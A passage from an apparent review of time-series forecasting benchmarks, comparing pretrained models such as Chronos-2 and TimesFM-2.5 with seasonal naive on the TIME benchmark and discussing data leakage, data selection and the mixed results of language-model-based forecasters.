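| Chronos-2 | 0.698 | 0.662 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.705 | 0.669 |
| TiRex | 0.716 | 0.683 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.728 | 0.703 |
| Toto 1.0 | 0.750 | 0.698 |
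| Sundial | 0.750 | 0.758 |

The results on TIME are good evidence that pretrained models can forecast series they have not seen. They don't rule out that memorization raised the models' scores on GIFT-Eval somewhat, because the two benchmarks contain different data and the seasonal naive baseline may be weaker on TIME.

Qiao and colleagues describe TIME as free from data leakage, which is hard to guarantee. Some of its sources have been public for years, including data on American vehicle sales since 1976 and a British online shop's records from 2009 to 2011. Developers could have trained models on them even if no benchmark had used them.

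Data selection may also increase the models' lead. Qiao and colleagues used a statistical test to flag series that look like pure noise, along with nearly constant ones, and generally removed them. This is sensible for a benchmark because no method can forecast noise. But a company's product data include such series too, and a plain average would forecast them as well as any network.

All 12 pretrained models beat seasonal naive on average, with a MASE between 17% and 34% lower, but not all of them beat it on every dataset. On coastal temperature and salinity readings taken every 15 minutes, the first Moirai had a MASE 26% higher than that of seasonal naive, while TimesFM-2.5's was 45% lower.

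The best models improved most over seasonal naive on strongly seasonal series. Chronos-2's MASE was 43% lower than seasonal naive's on these series and 35% lower on the others. The first Moirai showed the opposite pattern, with a MASE 15% lower on strongly seasonal series and 28% lower on the others. Newer models therefore seem to be much better at following a cycle, which seasonal naive already does well.

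The main results of TIME compare the pretrained models with each other and with seasonal naive, but not with ARIMA, Theta or a linear regression. The pretrained models still beat seasonal naive on fresh data, but the results don't show how a tuned autoregression would do. Many of the datasets contain long, frequently sampled series, which suit autoregression.

### Forecasters built on language models

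Some developers adapt language models to forecasting, hoping that the ability to continue a sentence will help a model continue a time series. Xu and colleagues report that Tan and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 and found that such forecasters often did worse than a simple attention network trained from scratch on only the target data.

In Xu and colleagues' tests, S²IP-LLM, which uses a language model, had an RMSE 1% lower than Auto-AR's, but one fine-tuning run took more than 24 hours on a graphics processor. GPT4TS was slightly worse than Auto-AR. S²IP-LLM's result shows that a forecaster containing a language model can be accurate, but attributing that accuracy to pretraining on text would require training the same network from random weights for comparison, as in Tan and colleagues' test.

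Xu and colleagues left out the well-known Time-LLM because they could not reproduce its published scores. On ETTh1 with 96 input steps, the published MSE was 0.362, but they got 0.405 when they ran the official code. Several other groups' results had also differed from the published ones.

The criticism does not apply to TimesFM-3, Chronos-2 or t0, which learn from time series instead of text. With these models, developers have largely avoided the question of whether language helps with forecasting.
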